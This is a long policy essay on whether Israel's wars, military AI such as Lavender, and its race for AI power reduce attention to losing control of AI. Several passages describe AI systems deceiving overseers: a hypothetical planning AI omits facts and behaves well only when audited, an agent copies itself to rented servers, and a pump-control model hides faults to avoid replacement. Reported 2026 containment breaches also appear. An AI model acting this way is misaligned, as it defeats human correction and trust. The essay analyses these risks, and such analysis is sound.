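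The other account is *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after military shorthand for civilian casualties. Associated Press' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers’ documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (2026) reports that they secretly filmed 24 military insiders on rooftops in Tel Aviv over three years. UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel* reports one interviewee's claim that Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes. Another said officers could approve up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking member of Hamas.

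The army replied that it could not verify who the witnesses were and that only people select and approve strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reports that the army acknowledges using AI to identify targets, which is more than it conceded in 2024, though the admission may cover only buildings.

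The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* defends the army's use of AI. In the article, Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, explains that software can compare ways of attacking the same building. For example, a missile from one side might endanger the house next door, while one from the opposite side would direct the blast into an open space. The article also notes that, according to Abraham's own 2024 report, strikes on people marked by Lavender still required an estimate of civilian harm. It concedes that this does not establish how many deaths the army accepted or how reliable its estimates were.

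### Two meanings of human control

When the army says that people control its AI, it means that a person approves each strike. In warnings about loss of control, human control means humanity's ability to correct or stop advanced AI. A system can be under either kind of control without the other.

When an officer approves a strike after spending 20 seconds on a suggestion from Lavender, the army formally has the human control it claims. But the approval is a weak safeguard, because checking that someone is male does not show that he is a militant. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. Even a conscientious officer would struggle to check the reasons for a score, because such programs don't show how they reached it. The officer could exercise real judgement if given an hour and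 the raw intelligence.

However careless the officer is, the army can still correct Lavender. It can raise the threshold, retrain the program or switch it off, without resistance from the program. If Abraham's sources are right, the intelligence unit checked a sample and found that about one in ten suggestions was wrong, and the army knowingly accepted those errors when it approved the system. This is a grave moral and legal charge, but it does not involve losing control of the AI.

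Commanders could also approve every strike carefully and still be unable to correct an AI system. Suppose that, some years from now, an army uses a far more capable system to plan its campaigns and write the intelligence summaries by which commanders judge the plans. The commanders spend an hour on every strike and reject some. But the system has learned to omit whatever would lead them to reject a plan it favours, and it writes accurate summaries whenever it recognises an audit. Checking a random sample would therefore produce a reassuring figure, and nobody could tell that anything was wrong.

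Careless approval could still make loss of control more likely. The International Committee of the Red Cross, cited by Human Rights Watch, is concerned that digital tools speed up war and leave less time for scrutiny. Officers who get used to approving suggestions in seconds may stop looking for errors, and an army that depends on the speed will be reluctant to switch the system off. Both problems would matter with a more capable system, though neither amounts to loss of control with one as simple as Lavender.

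### Whether one debate displaces the other

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its masters, such as Lavender. But it also calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and wants governments to nationalise AI companies, so its author worries about both. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Nobody appears to have tested whether reading about Lavender reduces concern about extinction.

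Megivern, writing for the American think tank Defense Priorities, argues that Lavender is a reason to widen the discussion of AI safety. Government leaders met in Seoul in 2024 to discuss safe AI but did not address its military uses. Megivern argues that their efforts will be ineffective unless they also regulate those uses. A debate about Lavender could also help prepare people to oversee more dangerous systems. If a parliament required an army to record what its software recommended, let outsiders test it and show that it could be switched off, inspectors would gain experience that they could later use on those systems.

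That has not happened in Israel, where the argument about *NAZA* was hardly about AI. Former prime minister Naftali Bennett called the film a "blood libel" and argued that a country that wanted to hurt Gazans would not send its soldiers to fight house to house. Netanyahu wanted the 24 interviewees to face consequences, and the chief of staff asked military prosecutors to investigate whether they had leaked secrets. Abraham told journalists that the core of the film was a system of killing. The two sides disagreed about what Israelis had done to Palestinians, which people can debate without having an opinion on superhuman AI.

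The army's answer that people approve every strike may even discourage Israelis from asking the larger question, because someone who hears it could easily conclude that AI is under human control in every sense. No survey has tested this, but the risk is more specific to Israel than the one The Nation describes, that talk of extinction distracts people from Lavender, since Israelis hear little such talk.

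### The gap between Jewish and Arab citizens

Jewish and Arab citizens live under the same missiles, but 57% of Arabs and only 32% of Jews rate AI a significant threat to humanity. This difference is a rough test of whether war leaves people too little attention for AI. If it did, Arabs should be less concerned than Jews, not more, because they are more exposed to the missiles. The Israel Democracy Institute (2026) found in February that 28.6% of Arabs had neither a protected room at home nor a shelter nearby, compared with 10.3% of Jews.

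The identity argument correctly predicts the direction of the gap, because Arabs have little attachment to the army and so have less reason to think well of its technology. Among Arabs, 42% trust the army's senior command and 51% do not. In the July 2025 survey, 66.5% of Arabs said that Israel could reduce Palestinian suffering but chose not to. When JPPI asked Arab citizens how Israeli they felt on a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 5.07.

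People under the same missile fire do not necessarily give it the same amount of attention, however. JPPI's *Israeli Society Index for December 2025* (2025) found that most Israelis saw Iran as an existential threat, while half of Arab respondents called the threat small or non-existent. An Arab nurse in Haifa may run to a shelter as often as her Jewish colleague but spend much less of the evening thinking about Iran, which would leave her more attention for AI, as the scarce-attention explanation requires. But she is also likely to be worried about crime, the issue Arab voters named most often before the election. The identity argument still fits the gap better than scarce attention does, though by a smaller margin than the difference in shelters suggests.

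The military AI explanation does not fit well enough to rule out others. Among respondents who rated a danger 5, the gap is 24 points for AI and 23 each for global warming and social media, which suggests a common cause rather than one specific to military AI.

One possible cause is the survey method. People may be more likely to choose the end of a scale when they hear the options, as the Arabs interviewed by telephone did, than when they see them. The similar ratings for nuclear weapons are evidence against this, but not decisive evidence, because 64% of Jews gave nuclear weapons a 5, which left less room for a difference.

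Distrust of the state could also account for much of the gap. A Palestinian citizen who has read about a language model trained on Palestinian conversations has a good reason to fear AI even if AI always follows orders. She might tell JPPI that AI is very dangerous while thinking only of surveillance. In that case, relations with the army would explain why Arabs are more worried, but they would be worried about AI that does what it is told. Low concern among Jews might likewise mean only that they don't expect the state to use AI against them.

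The Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority whose men the army conscripts, would make a better test. They averaged 8.50 on JPPI's scale of feeling Israeli, compared with 4.79 for Muslims and 4.50 for Christians. If identification with the army and the state reduces concern about AI, Druze should be closer to Jews than to other Arabs in their level of concern. JPPI's 202 Arab respondents would have included too few Druze to test this.

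Political differences suggest that any effect of identity on views of AI is modest. On the right, 96% of respondents thought launching the second Iran campaign was the right decision, compared with 35% in the centre-left. The gap on AI was much smaller, with 26% of the right and 41% of the centre-left rating it a significant threat. If gratitude for military success strongly affected views of AI, that gap should be larger, although supporting one campaign is not the same as identifying with the army.

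JPPI could test the identity argument more directly with its May survey, which asked the same people how much they trusted the army's command and how dangerous they thought AI was. The argument would have its first direct support if, among Jews of similar age, religiosity and politics, those who trusted the command were less worried about AI than those who did not.

### Defensiveness about foreign criticism

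Military AI could reduce concern about existential risk even among Israelis who don't feel grateful for it. When they hear foreigners condemn their army's use of AI, they may become defensive and dismiss all criticism of AI, including warnings of extinction.

The best evidence for this comes from researchers Goldman interviewed in November 2023. Nearly 200 people working in AI had signed an open letter that condemned the use of AI in war and called for an end to defence contracts with Israel. The letter did not condemn the Hamas attack or mention the hostages. Dan Kotliar, who studies AI ethics at the University of Haifa, said he used to treat some leading ethicists abroad as a gold standard, but that technology workers could no longer look at them in the same way. He read the letter as "another hateful call to weaken Israel". Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University, who is critical of some uses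 of technology, said reviewers abroad were treating Israelis' scientific papers like social media fights.

These researchers had lost trust in particular critics, partly because of what the critics had failed to say about Hamas. None said they had become more sceptical about loss of control. The letter's signatories also included the managing director of the AI Now Institute, which holds that AI safety should focus on present failures. If Israelis stopped listening to people like her, that would not by itself make extinction warnings less credible.

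One interview instead supports the crowding-out argument that war leaves people little attention for AI. Talia Ringer, an Israeli-American computer scientist in Illinois whose family had lost relatives in the attack, did not find the letter especially objectionable and thought it important to worry about technology in war. But Ringer told Goldman that it was hard to care about AI when the events since 7 October had consumed their life. This is one person's account, given six weeks after the attack.

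The reaction to *NAZA* shows that defensiveness about the army is still strong. Netanyahu, his ministers and his election rivals all attacked the film, and Sega reports that the politicians and officers who condemned it admitted they had not seen it. The culture minister called it treason and wanted to revoke the directors' citizenship, which he cannot do on his own authority. But Yeni Şafak's *Israeli filmmakers back NAZA creators after 'treason' claims* reports that more than 200 Israeli filmmakers signed a petition supporting the directors.

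There is little sign that this hostility extended to warnings about extinction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days before the film's premiere, and Israel Hayom explained his fears at length without treating them as an attack on Israel. The Israeli backlash against climate activists shows that such hostility can spread from one subject to another, but in that case the same people were campaigning on both. Most of the best-known people who warn of extinction from AI are not among those who condemn Lavender.

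An experiment could test whether hostility to foreign criticism of Israel's military AI also reduces concern about losing control of AI. Researchers could show one group of Israelis a foreign organisation's criticism of Lavender, show a second group the same criticism from an Israeli officer, and show a third group nothing, then ask everyone how much the risk of losing control concerns them. If defensiveness is the cause, the foreign criticism should lower concern more than the officer's does.

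## State policy that treats AI as a race for national power

In recent years, Israeli ministers and officials have described AI mainly as a contest between states that Israel must not lose. Even if most Israelis feared losing control of AI, officials could still leave that danger out of policy. If Israel's wars are the reason officials describe AI this way, the wars could be holding back policy on existential AI risk without using up anyone's attention or capacity for worry.

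### How survival changes the argument

The theory of securitisation, developed by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), describes how some issues become matters of security while others remain ordinary politics. First, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the relevant audience, such as parliament or the voters, accepts this, whether or not the threat is real, the government can break rules that would otherwise bind it, for example by acting in secret or spending without the usual scrutiny. If the audience does not accept it, the issue has not been securitised, and the attempt remains what the theory calls a securitising move.

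The label matters in practice because a finance ministry that can make a transport minister wait two years for a railway would struggle to make a general wait that long for missile interceptors.

Applied to AI, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Israel's survival depends on staying among the leading countries in AI.
2. The main danger from AI is therefore falling behind.
3. Caution slows a country down and so adds to the danger.
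4. The state should therefore make little provision for loss of control.

Step 3 is the weakest. Requiring every new model to wait six months for a licence would slow a country down, but an office of twenty people testing foreign models would not. Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 either, because an AI system that nobody could stop would also threaten Israel's survival. Treating AI as a security issue leads officials to neglect loss of control only if they assume that the threat comes from other people.

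### From national plan to existential necessity

Israeli governments treated AI as a security matter before the present wars. The two men who led Netanyahu's 2018 national AI plan had already planned the country's cyber sector, and one of them was a retired major general. The plan's title stated the aim of strengthening national security and "scientific-technological resilience".

The next programme sounded more civilian. In 2021 the Israeli cabinet adopted *Government Resolution No. 212* and directed a team led by the innovation ministry to write a national plan. The plan was to take account of internationally accepted legal and ethical principles, such as those the OECD issued in 2019.

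The language of state policy had changed again by August 2025, when the Nagel Committee reported. Its chairman, Jacob Nagel, is a retired brigadier general whom Netanyahu had also asked to plan the defence budget. The committee argued that whoever leads in AI will shape the geopolitical and economic order, and that Israel's security has always depended on a qualitative edge over larger enemies. INSS quotes its conclusion that leadership in AI is "not a strategic option but an existential necessity". The committee feared that Israel would have too little AI. People who warn of extinction use "existential" for nearly the opposite danger, that AI will become too powerful for anyone to control.

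The Hamas attack of October 2023 may have strengthened this view. In *Why Israel can't afford to fall behind the AI arms race*, an opinion piece from early 2025, Beery accuses the government of treating AI as it had treated Hamas before the attack, as a threat that limited economic measures could manage. He concludes that Israel needs a strategy for a "race for power". The attack also supports a different lesson, that a state should prepare for dangers its experts consider remote, which would apply well to loss of control over AI. But Beery is one writer, and the committee's appeal to a qualitative edge draws on a doctrine much older than the attack.

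### INSS's objections to the plan

The committee wanted Israel to rank among the top five countries in an index of national AI capacity by the British company Tortoise Media. It also wanted a state-owned supercomputer by the end of 2029, with about 60,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run large AI models. The supercomputer would cost about 18 billion of the 25 billion shekels the committee proposed to spend.

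In INSS's critique, Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin argue that both aims are largely status symbols. The Tortoise index does not adjust for a country's size, so Israel would have to spend disproportionately for its population just to hold its place. Hardware costs for training models have been doubling every nine months. If that continued, keeping up would cost about a hundred times as much after five years. Most of the uses the committee had in mind, such as better public services, require running existing models, which takes far less computing power than training new ones.

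Rankings can also mislead. Israel rose sharply in two other indices in 2024, and one of those results met the committee's target before the committee had finished its work. Sobelman and Genkin attribute the rise to an error by the compilers, who mistook the innovation and justice ministries' principles for regulating AI for official national policy, although the government had never approved them.

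When Sobelman and Genkin warn in their article's title of "rushing toward the AI abyss", they mean waste. They would rather give universities their own centre and attract private data centres than build one huge state computer. They agree that AI could contribute a great deal to the qualitative edge on which Israel's security depends, and INSS, the country's best-known security institute, where both are specialists, had earlier recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. Their long critique of the government's plan is careful and often convincing, but they do not ask whether a country that pursues ever more capable AI should also prepare for losing control of it.

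### The National AI Directorate

The government approved a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office on 25 September 2025. About three weeks later, Netanyahu's office appointed Erez Askal to lead it without holding a public tender, according to CTech's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy*. Askal had commanded Unit 9900, the army's visual intelligence unit. CTech says the appointment "passed quietly" because the public was waiting for the hostages to return from Gaza. This is a small but fairly clear case of war taking attention from AI policy, though it concerns an appointment rather than a warning about extinction.

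The Directorate's stated purpose is to make Israel a "global AI superpower". The Jerusalem Post quotes the office's announcement that the Directorate would promote innovation, regulation, infrastructure and research. The same body therefore has to speed up AI development and help set its limits. In May 2026 the cabinet approved a preliminary work plan. JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators* describes the plan as meant to secure technological superiority and keep Israel in "the first line of world powers".

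A fuller resolution followed on 16 June. Israel National News lists its eight main provisions:

- more computing infrastructure under national control, with a goal of 100,000 processors
- a national quantum computer
- international alliances
- training in schools, universities and workplaces
- a strategy for changes in the labour market
- a national AI institute and "acceleration hubs"
- AI for cyber security, AI in physical machines, and defences against deepfakes
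- better public services

None of the eight items mentions testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour or preparing for loss of control. The list is a summary, so the full resolution may contain something on safety that the list omits. A testing unit could also exist inside the cyber directorate or the defence ministry without appearing in the list or the resolution. But the government evidently didn't consider such work worth announcing.

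Both decisions came during the ceasefire with Iran that began in April, but the language of superiority did not soften. This is consistent with the race being settled policy rather than a reaction to the latest fighting. Quantum computing received similar treatment, with a promise to rely on Israeli technology where possible, so the policy reflects a general approach to strategic technologies more than a particular view of AI.

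### Emergency language, ordinary budgets

The securitising move has not fully succeeded, because the Directorate cannot override other parts of the state. Globes reports that the finance ministry cut a planned increase in the Directorate's budget for processors from 2.5 billion shekels to 1 billion. The electricity regulator then stopped approving grid connections for data centres for four months while it reconsidered its policy. The Directorate has about twenty employees, and in August its officials would say only that various ventures would cost "dozens" or "hundreds" of millions of shekels.

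Askal nevertheless kept his targets. JNS's *Israel's national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026) reports that in a speech at Tel Aviv University on 9 November, he called for 2 gigawatts of energy infrastructure, 100,000 graphics processors, a sovereign foundation model (a general-purpose model under Israeli control) and an Israeli quantum computer. The state's civilian supercomputer has access to about 4,000 processors. Globes calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would cost $13.5 billion, and reports that officials would settle for buying 3,000 to 6,000 and encouraging private companies to buy the rest.

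The security framing has influenced who runs AI policy and how they justify it more than what the state spends. Askal and several of his staff come from the army or the defence ministry, and the head of the new AI institute ran a planning department in the army's computing directorate. Some Israelis also want the state to use exceptional means. Ynet's opinion piece on the "first AI prime minister" said existing steps fell far short of the "wartime national effort" it called for. It argued that only the Prime Minister's Office could make the security establishment, usually the most powerful part of government, work with civilian ministries.

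The institute itself plans 10 to 14 projects a year on much less dramatic problems. Those Askal named include mathematics teaching for nine-year-olds, traffic on Route 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. In June he distanced Israel from the race. The Jerusalem Post quotes him calling the great powers' competition over research, energy and models a "crazy-paced arms race" and saying that Israel's advantage lay in putting AI to use in real life.

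This makes step 3 of the argument still weaker for Israel. A country that builds frontier models may fear that any delay will help a rival. Israel does not build them, so it could test other countries' models, or pay for research on controlling them, without slowing the part of AI in which Askal thinks it can win. But it would probably have little influence on the foreign companies that build them, and officials may have neglected loss of control simply because they saw nothing useful for Israel to do, a reason that does not depend on war.

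### Who holds the switch

"Whoever controls AI will have the power to switch entire countries on or off," Askal said in November. In the Hebrew version that the prime minister's account posted, the claim follows from a prediction that national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years. The reasoning is that once electricity, water and hospitals depend on AI, anyone who can cut off the AI can cut them off too.

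Askal did not say whom he had in mind, but the Directorate's plans suggest he meant another state, possibly a friendly one, or a company that yields to a state. When the government approved the June resolution, he warned that some countries would have to rely on technology developed by others. Globes reports that the sovereign model is meant to protect Israel from depending on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and from arbitrary decisions to deny Israeli institutions access to AI "under future political circumstances". In Beery's earlier version of the image, a few executives in a Californian boardroom hold the switch. Neither he nor Askal describes a case in which people lose control of the switch to the AI itself.

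Losing access to a foreign AI system and losing control of an AI system call for different precautions. Suppose Israel's water company lets an AI system run its pumps. In the case Askal worries about, an American supplier withdraws the model after a quarrel between the two governments, and the pumps stop. An Israeli model running on Israeli computers would prevent that. In a loss-of-control case, the model remains available but has learned to hide faults from the engineers so that they will not replace it. Building the model in Israel would not prevent this, because an Israeli company could train such a system as easily as an American one.

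AI sovereignty might still help after something had gone wrong, because a state can cut the power to machines it owns but not to a data centre in Texas. But if the country's water depended on the system, cutting the power would also stop the pumps, and a government might delay too long. By speeding up the use of AI to run infrastructure, the Directorate would create one of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues name, a deployment that gives AI systems the opportunity. Askal said that Israel must develop trustworthy and secure systems with clear accountability, but JNS reports no measures for achieving this, although it gives figures for the computing goals.

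Israel's sovereignty would be incomplete even on Askal's terms. In August the government was planning to build its own supercomputer abroad because construction would be quicker there. American and Israeli officials have also been discussing Project Spire, under which Israel would lease land in the Negev desert to the United States for a secure site where AI models could be trained. The Jerusalem Post says the American aim is to protect technology from China and cement US dominance in AI, so Israel would be hosting part of another country's race.

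### What Israel has signed

Israel has taken part in at least two international statements that directly concern losing control of AI, the first less than a month after the Hamas attack. That was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The official text, published by the UK government, is presented as a joint statement of the countries attending, and LUMSA, an Italian university, lists Israel among the countries represented. In a passage about frontier AI, the declaration encourages developers to be open about how they will measure and limit harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control". In May 2024 Israel also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which names AI systems' potential to evade human oversight as a severe risk.

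Israel could therefore still join international discussions of loss of control over AI while fighting a war. Joining took little of its officials' time and committed it to nothing enforceable, so it shows little about how much the government cared. It does suggest that the war left some room for the subject.

Israel has signed one AI treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Israel signed the convention on 5 September 2024 but had not ratified it as of October 2026. The Council of Europe also lists Israel as a signatory, with the European Union as the only party. Without ratification, the convention's obligations do not bind Israel. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States have not ratified it either.

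The treaty has only limited bearing on loss of control. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Israel signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it applies human rights law to AI and sets principles such as accountability, privacy and reliability. It leaves out national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, so a government can accept it without restricting the AI systems its army uses. Israel's innovation minister, Gila Gamliel, presented the signing partly as a matter of national standing, saying in All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty* that it will place Israel "at the forefront of the world's advanced countries".

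Israel has been more reluctant to endorse international statements on military AI. Ynetnews reports that more than 60 countries endorsed a call for responsible military use at a summit in the Netherlands in early 2023, and Israel declined. That November, Israel was also not among the first 31 countries to endorse an American declaration on the same subject. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that Israel and Ukraine stayed out because both were using AI in their wars. That may explain Israel's absence in November, but it had declined the earlier call about eight months before the Hamas attack.

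| Statement or treaty | Israel's position | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch summit's call to action on military AI, early 2023 | Did not endorse it | Indirect, through human responsibility for weapons |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Attended the summit that issued it | Names "issues of control", but is not binding |
| US declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Not among the first 31 endorsers | Indirect, through human responsibility for weapons |
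| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Names the potential to evade human oversight, but is not binding |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signed, but had not ratified by October 2026 | Reliability and accountability, with defence left out |

The pattern fits a state that accepts general statements about safety but avoids limits on its own weapons. Other military powers do the same. Waldersee, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that only about a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain agreed to a declaration, and that the United States and China did not. She says governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would be safer if all of them accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. This gives Israel a reason to refuse limits on autonomous weapons while Iran refuses them too, but not to avoid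 studying how to keep control of AI, since that research would not make Israel weaker if Iran ignored the results.

### Safety work under another name

Israel might be doing some work on loss of control and calling it cyber security. The Directorate treats the combination of AI and cyber security as one of the country's two main strengths, and Askal works closely with the head of the national cyber directorate. The two fields also overlap. In July and August 2026, several incidents became public in which frontier models broke through the limits meant to contain them and acted against real computer systems. Familiar security measures, such as isolating the test machines and monitoring their outgoing traffic, could have caught much of this.

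Those measures would also help against the rogue agent that copies itself to rented servers. A security team would look for unauthorised accounts, unexplained payments and missing logs. It would be less likely to notice that the agent had earlier behaved well only when it recognised a test. Cyber security mostly assumes an attacker who has to break in, but this agent already has its operator's permission to open accounts and run code. The closest familiar case is a disloyal employee, who also has authorised access but can't copy himself.

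Private testing companies work where the two fields meet. AI companies named one of them, Irregular, as their testing partner in incidents in 2026. Even if Irregular counts as Israeli, a contract between a private tester and a foreign AI company does not give the Israeli state the results or any power to act on them. Such testing would contribute to public policy only if the government bought the same tests for the models it plans to use to run water, electricity and hospitals.

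Treating AI safety as a cyber security problem has an advantage in Israel, where cyber security has money, prestige and people who know how to attack a system before an enemy does. An official would probably find it easier to persuade generals to support a unit that stops AI agents from escaping their networks than one that prevents human extinction. But such a unit might spend most of its time looking for Iranian hackers.

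### Whether security experts are complacent

An American survey casts doubt on the assumption, made so far in this argument, that national security professionals see AI as a way to win and pay little attention to losing control of it. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the specialists, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and they included retired generals and former senior officials.

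The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much risk of such a catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

The 61% figure is weaker than it sounds because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, and 16% of the 56 put the risk and the limit in the same range, so it is impossible to tell which was higher. The risk clearly exceeded the limit for 45%. The question also covered any catastrophe caused by AI, so a respondent might have been thinking of terrorists using it to make a virus. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

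In a separate survey question about control, the median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) specifies that people would have no way to regain control, which matches the strict sense of the term. But it wrongly presents the 33% as the share of experts who expected this to happen.

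The sample probably overstates how worried such people are. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and more than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, supported the survey. Officials who think AI is just another piece of equipment would have had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey, even for $150. On the other hand, the survey closed on 15 July, before the breach of Hugging Face became public, so the answers do not reflect the alarm that followed.

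Even with these limits, the results show that people who think in terms of national security can still worry about losing control of AI, though this thinking does seem to affect which danger they mention first. Asked for the three main threats from AI to US security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. That order resembles Askal's, which also puts the enemy ahead of AI itself.

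American policy shows that such worries need not slow a government down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a line from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what AI systems do and what people intend. Their respondents leaned slightly towards caution and, given the choice, would not have prioritised highly autonomous general-purpose models. Many of them had served the American government, which was doing roughly the opposite even though the country was not under missile attack.

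Israeli officials could likewise be privately worried about AI while their government races, but no comparable survey of them seems to exist. The closest is INSS's poll of experts, who chose from a list of threats that omitted AI, whereas the Americans answered more than 70 questions about it. If INSS had asked its experts how likely people were to lose control of AI, their answers might have been just as alarming.

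## The technology sector's economic weight and who speaks about AI risk

Many Israelis earn their living from AI or from companies that use it, and the state depends heavily on the taxes they pay. If that is enough to keep people from worrying about losing control of AI, premise 3 of the crowding-out argument is false, because the sector would be no less important in peacetime.

The latest annual figures come from the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026), which uses Central Bureau of Statistics data. The income tax figure is older and comes from the Authority's *New Report Shows High-Tech Workers Account for 85% of Sector-Related Tax Payments*, a joint study with the finance ministry.

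| Measure | Technology sector's share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output (GDP) | 18.3% | 2025 |
| Economic growth | About 50% | 2025 |
| Exports | 58% | 2025 |
| Employees aged 25 to 64 | 11.4% | 2025 |
| Income tax | About 36% | 2021 |

The Authority estimates that the sector's share of income tax probably rose between 2021 and 2023. High wages account for most of it. The average technology wage was 35,760 shekels a month in May 2026, according to Calcalist, while the average for the whole economy was 15,223 shekels in June, according to Globes' *Average wage rises, tech wages jump*. The Aaron Institute, an economic research centre at Reichman University, has a higher count of technology workers, at 570,000 or 16.3% of the workforce, according to Ynet's *Israel’s high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears*. The institute's head, Zvi Eckstein, calls high tech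 "the battleship of Israel's economy" in Ynet's *‘The battleship of Israel’s economy’*.

The war has also changed what the sector sells. Its output grew by an average of 6.5% a year from 2008 to 2022, but only 1.9% a year from 2023 to 2025. Makers of computers, electronics and optical equipment led the recovery in 2025, with growth of 20.7%. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский хайтек 2026*, the Israel Innovation Authority links this to the AI boom and to demand from the defence sector, which also accounts for a growing share of new start-ups. Ynet reports that defence exports have more than doubled in five years. The Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength with Increase in GDP, Fundraising, Exits* (2026) puts the share of all 2025 investment that went to companies whose core business is AI at 35%, although the preface to the full report gives 32.5%. Economic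 interest in AI is therefore partly tied to the war, and a long peace might weaken the part that depends on defence orders.

### Three ways money could reduce concern

The simplest explanation is material interest. Someone whose income depends on an AI company has a motive to doubt people who call AI dangerous. If this is right, the sector's employees, their families and its investors would be the least worried about AI.

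Technology workers are too few to account for much of the national figure. In JPPI's survey, 38% of Israelis rated AI a significant threat to humanity. If technology workers made up 11.4% of the respondents and none of them gave that answer, the share among everyone else would have been 43%, or 45% on the Aaron Institute's wider count. Even in this extreme case, the workers would lower the national figure by only five to seven points. Their families could lower it somewhat further. Other Israelis benefit from the taxes the sector pays, but few people can have been thinking about tax revenue when asked about threats to humanity.

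Material interest is consistent with some of the differences between groups in concern about AI. Jews who are not ultra-Orthodox paid 97.1% of the income tax from technology companies in 2021, so Arabs have much less to lose if AI development slows, and they are more worried about AI. Material interest fits the political differences among Jews less well. Non-ultra-Orthodox Jewish men working in Tel Aviv and central Israel paid 57% of that tax, and Tel Aviv votes well to the left of the country as a whole, yet concern about AI is lowest on the right. Comparing ultra-Orthodox Jews with secular Jews of the same age would test the explanation further. Few ultra-Orthodox Jews work in technology, so they should be more worried if material interest matters.

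Using AI every day could reassure people wherever they work. If so, the heaviest users should worry least. In the November study that The Jerusalem Post reported, 73% of Israelis described AI's effect on how they search and learn as positive, and 25% had used it to write computer code. Ynet cites Anthropic data showing that Israel uses the company's model, Claude, more than any other country relative to its working-age population. Pew found that younger Israelis are more excited about AI than older ones, which this explanation would also predict.

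Knowing about AI's faults does not seem to make people more afraid of it. In the November study, 59% of Jews knew that AI models can generate incorrect information, compared with 29% of Arabs, yet Jews are less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a court ruling may even doubt that such a clumsy tool could lead to anything uncontrollable. But neither study surveyed the same people about both their use of AI and the danger to humanity, so the link between experience and concern is a guess.

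The technology sector's economic weight could also influence the government without changing what the public fears. A finance minister who collects a third of income tax from one sector may hesitate to support a law that could drive it abroad. The sector can move because many of its workers and investors are already abroad. The share of private Israeli technology companies' employees who work in Israel fell from 69% in January 2019 to 62% in March 2026, and foreign investors supplied 70% of venture capital in 2025. If so, ministers and officials should be the least willing to discuss AI's dangers, whatever voters think. Public concern might then stay low because politicians rarely discuss the subject.

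However, the Authority's list of the sector's main challenges does not include regulation. The listed challenges are the falling dollar, the concentration of investment in fewer companies, expansion abroad, and output that remains below its pre-2023 trend. Rules for frontier models would also have little direct effect on companies that do not train them.

The public is not especially protective of technology companies either. In an OECD survey from late 2024, 43% of Israelis supported taxing robots and technology companies to deal with the effects on jobs, and 23% opposed it. Support had risen by 11 points in two years.

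### What Israelis expect AI to do to their jobs

The same survey has the best Israeli data on worry about AI by occupation. For the survey, called Risks That Matter, the OECD questioned more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 64 in each country in November and December 2024. Aviram-Nitzan and Ben-Eliya (2026) analysed the Israeli answers for IDI in *סקר Risks That Matter בנושא השפעת ההתפתחויות הטכנולוגיות על שוק העבודה*. The Israeli survey was online and only in Hebrew, so it probably under-represents Arabs and ultra-Orthodox Jews.

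Respondents rated how likely various changes were, from 1 for very unlikely to 4 for very likely. The averages were:

| Expected change | Israel | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| **In my own work, within 5 years** | | |
| Technology will improve my work-life balance | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Technology will make my work less stressful or demanding | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| A robot will replace me | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| **In the whole labour market, within 5 to 10 years** | | |
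| AI will create many new jobs | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Many people will have to retrain because of AI | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| AI will increase inequality | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Israelis expected more positive changes to their own work than the OECD average, and they feared replacement by a robot less than people in most surveyed countries. But the share who thought AI software was likely to replace them, 28%, was close to the OECD average. Another 29% expected to lose their jobs because they could not keep up with new technology, seven points more than in 2022.

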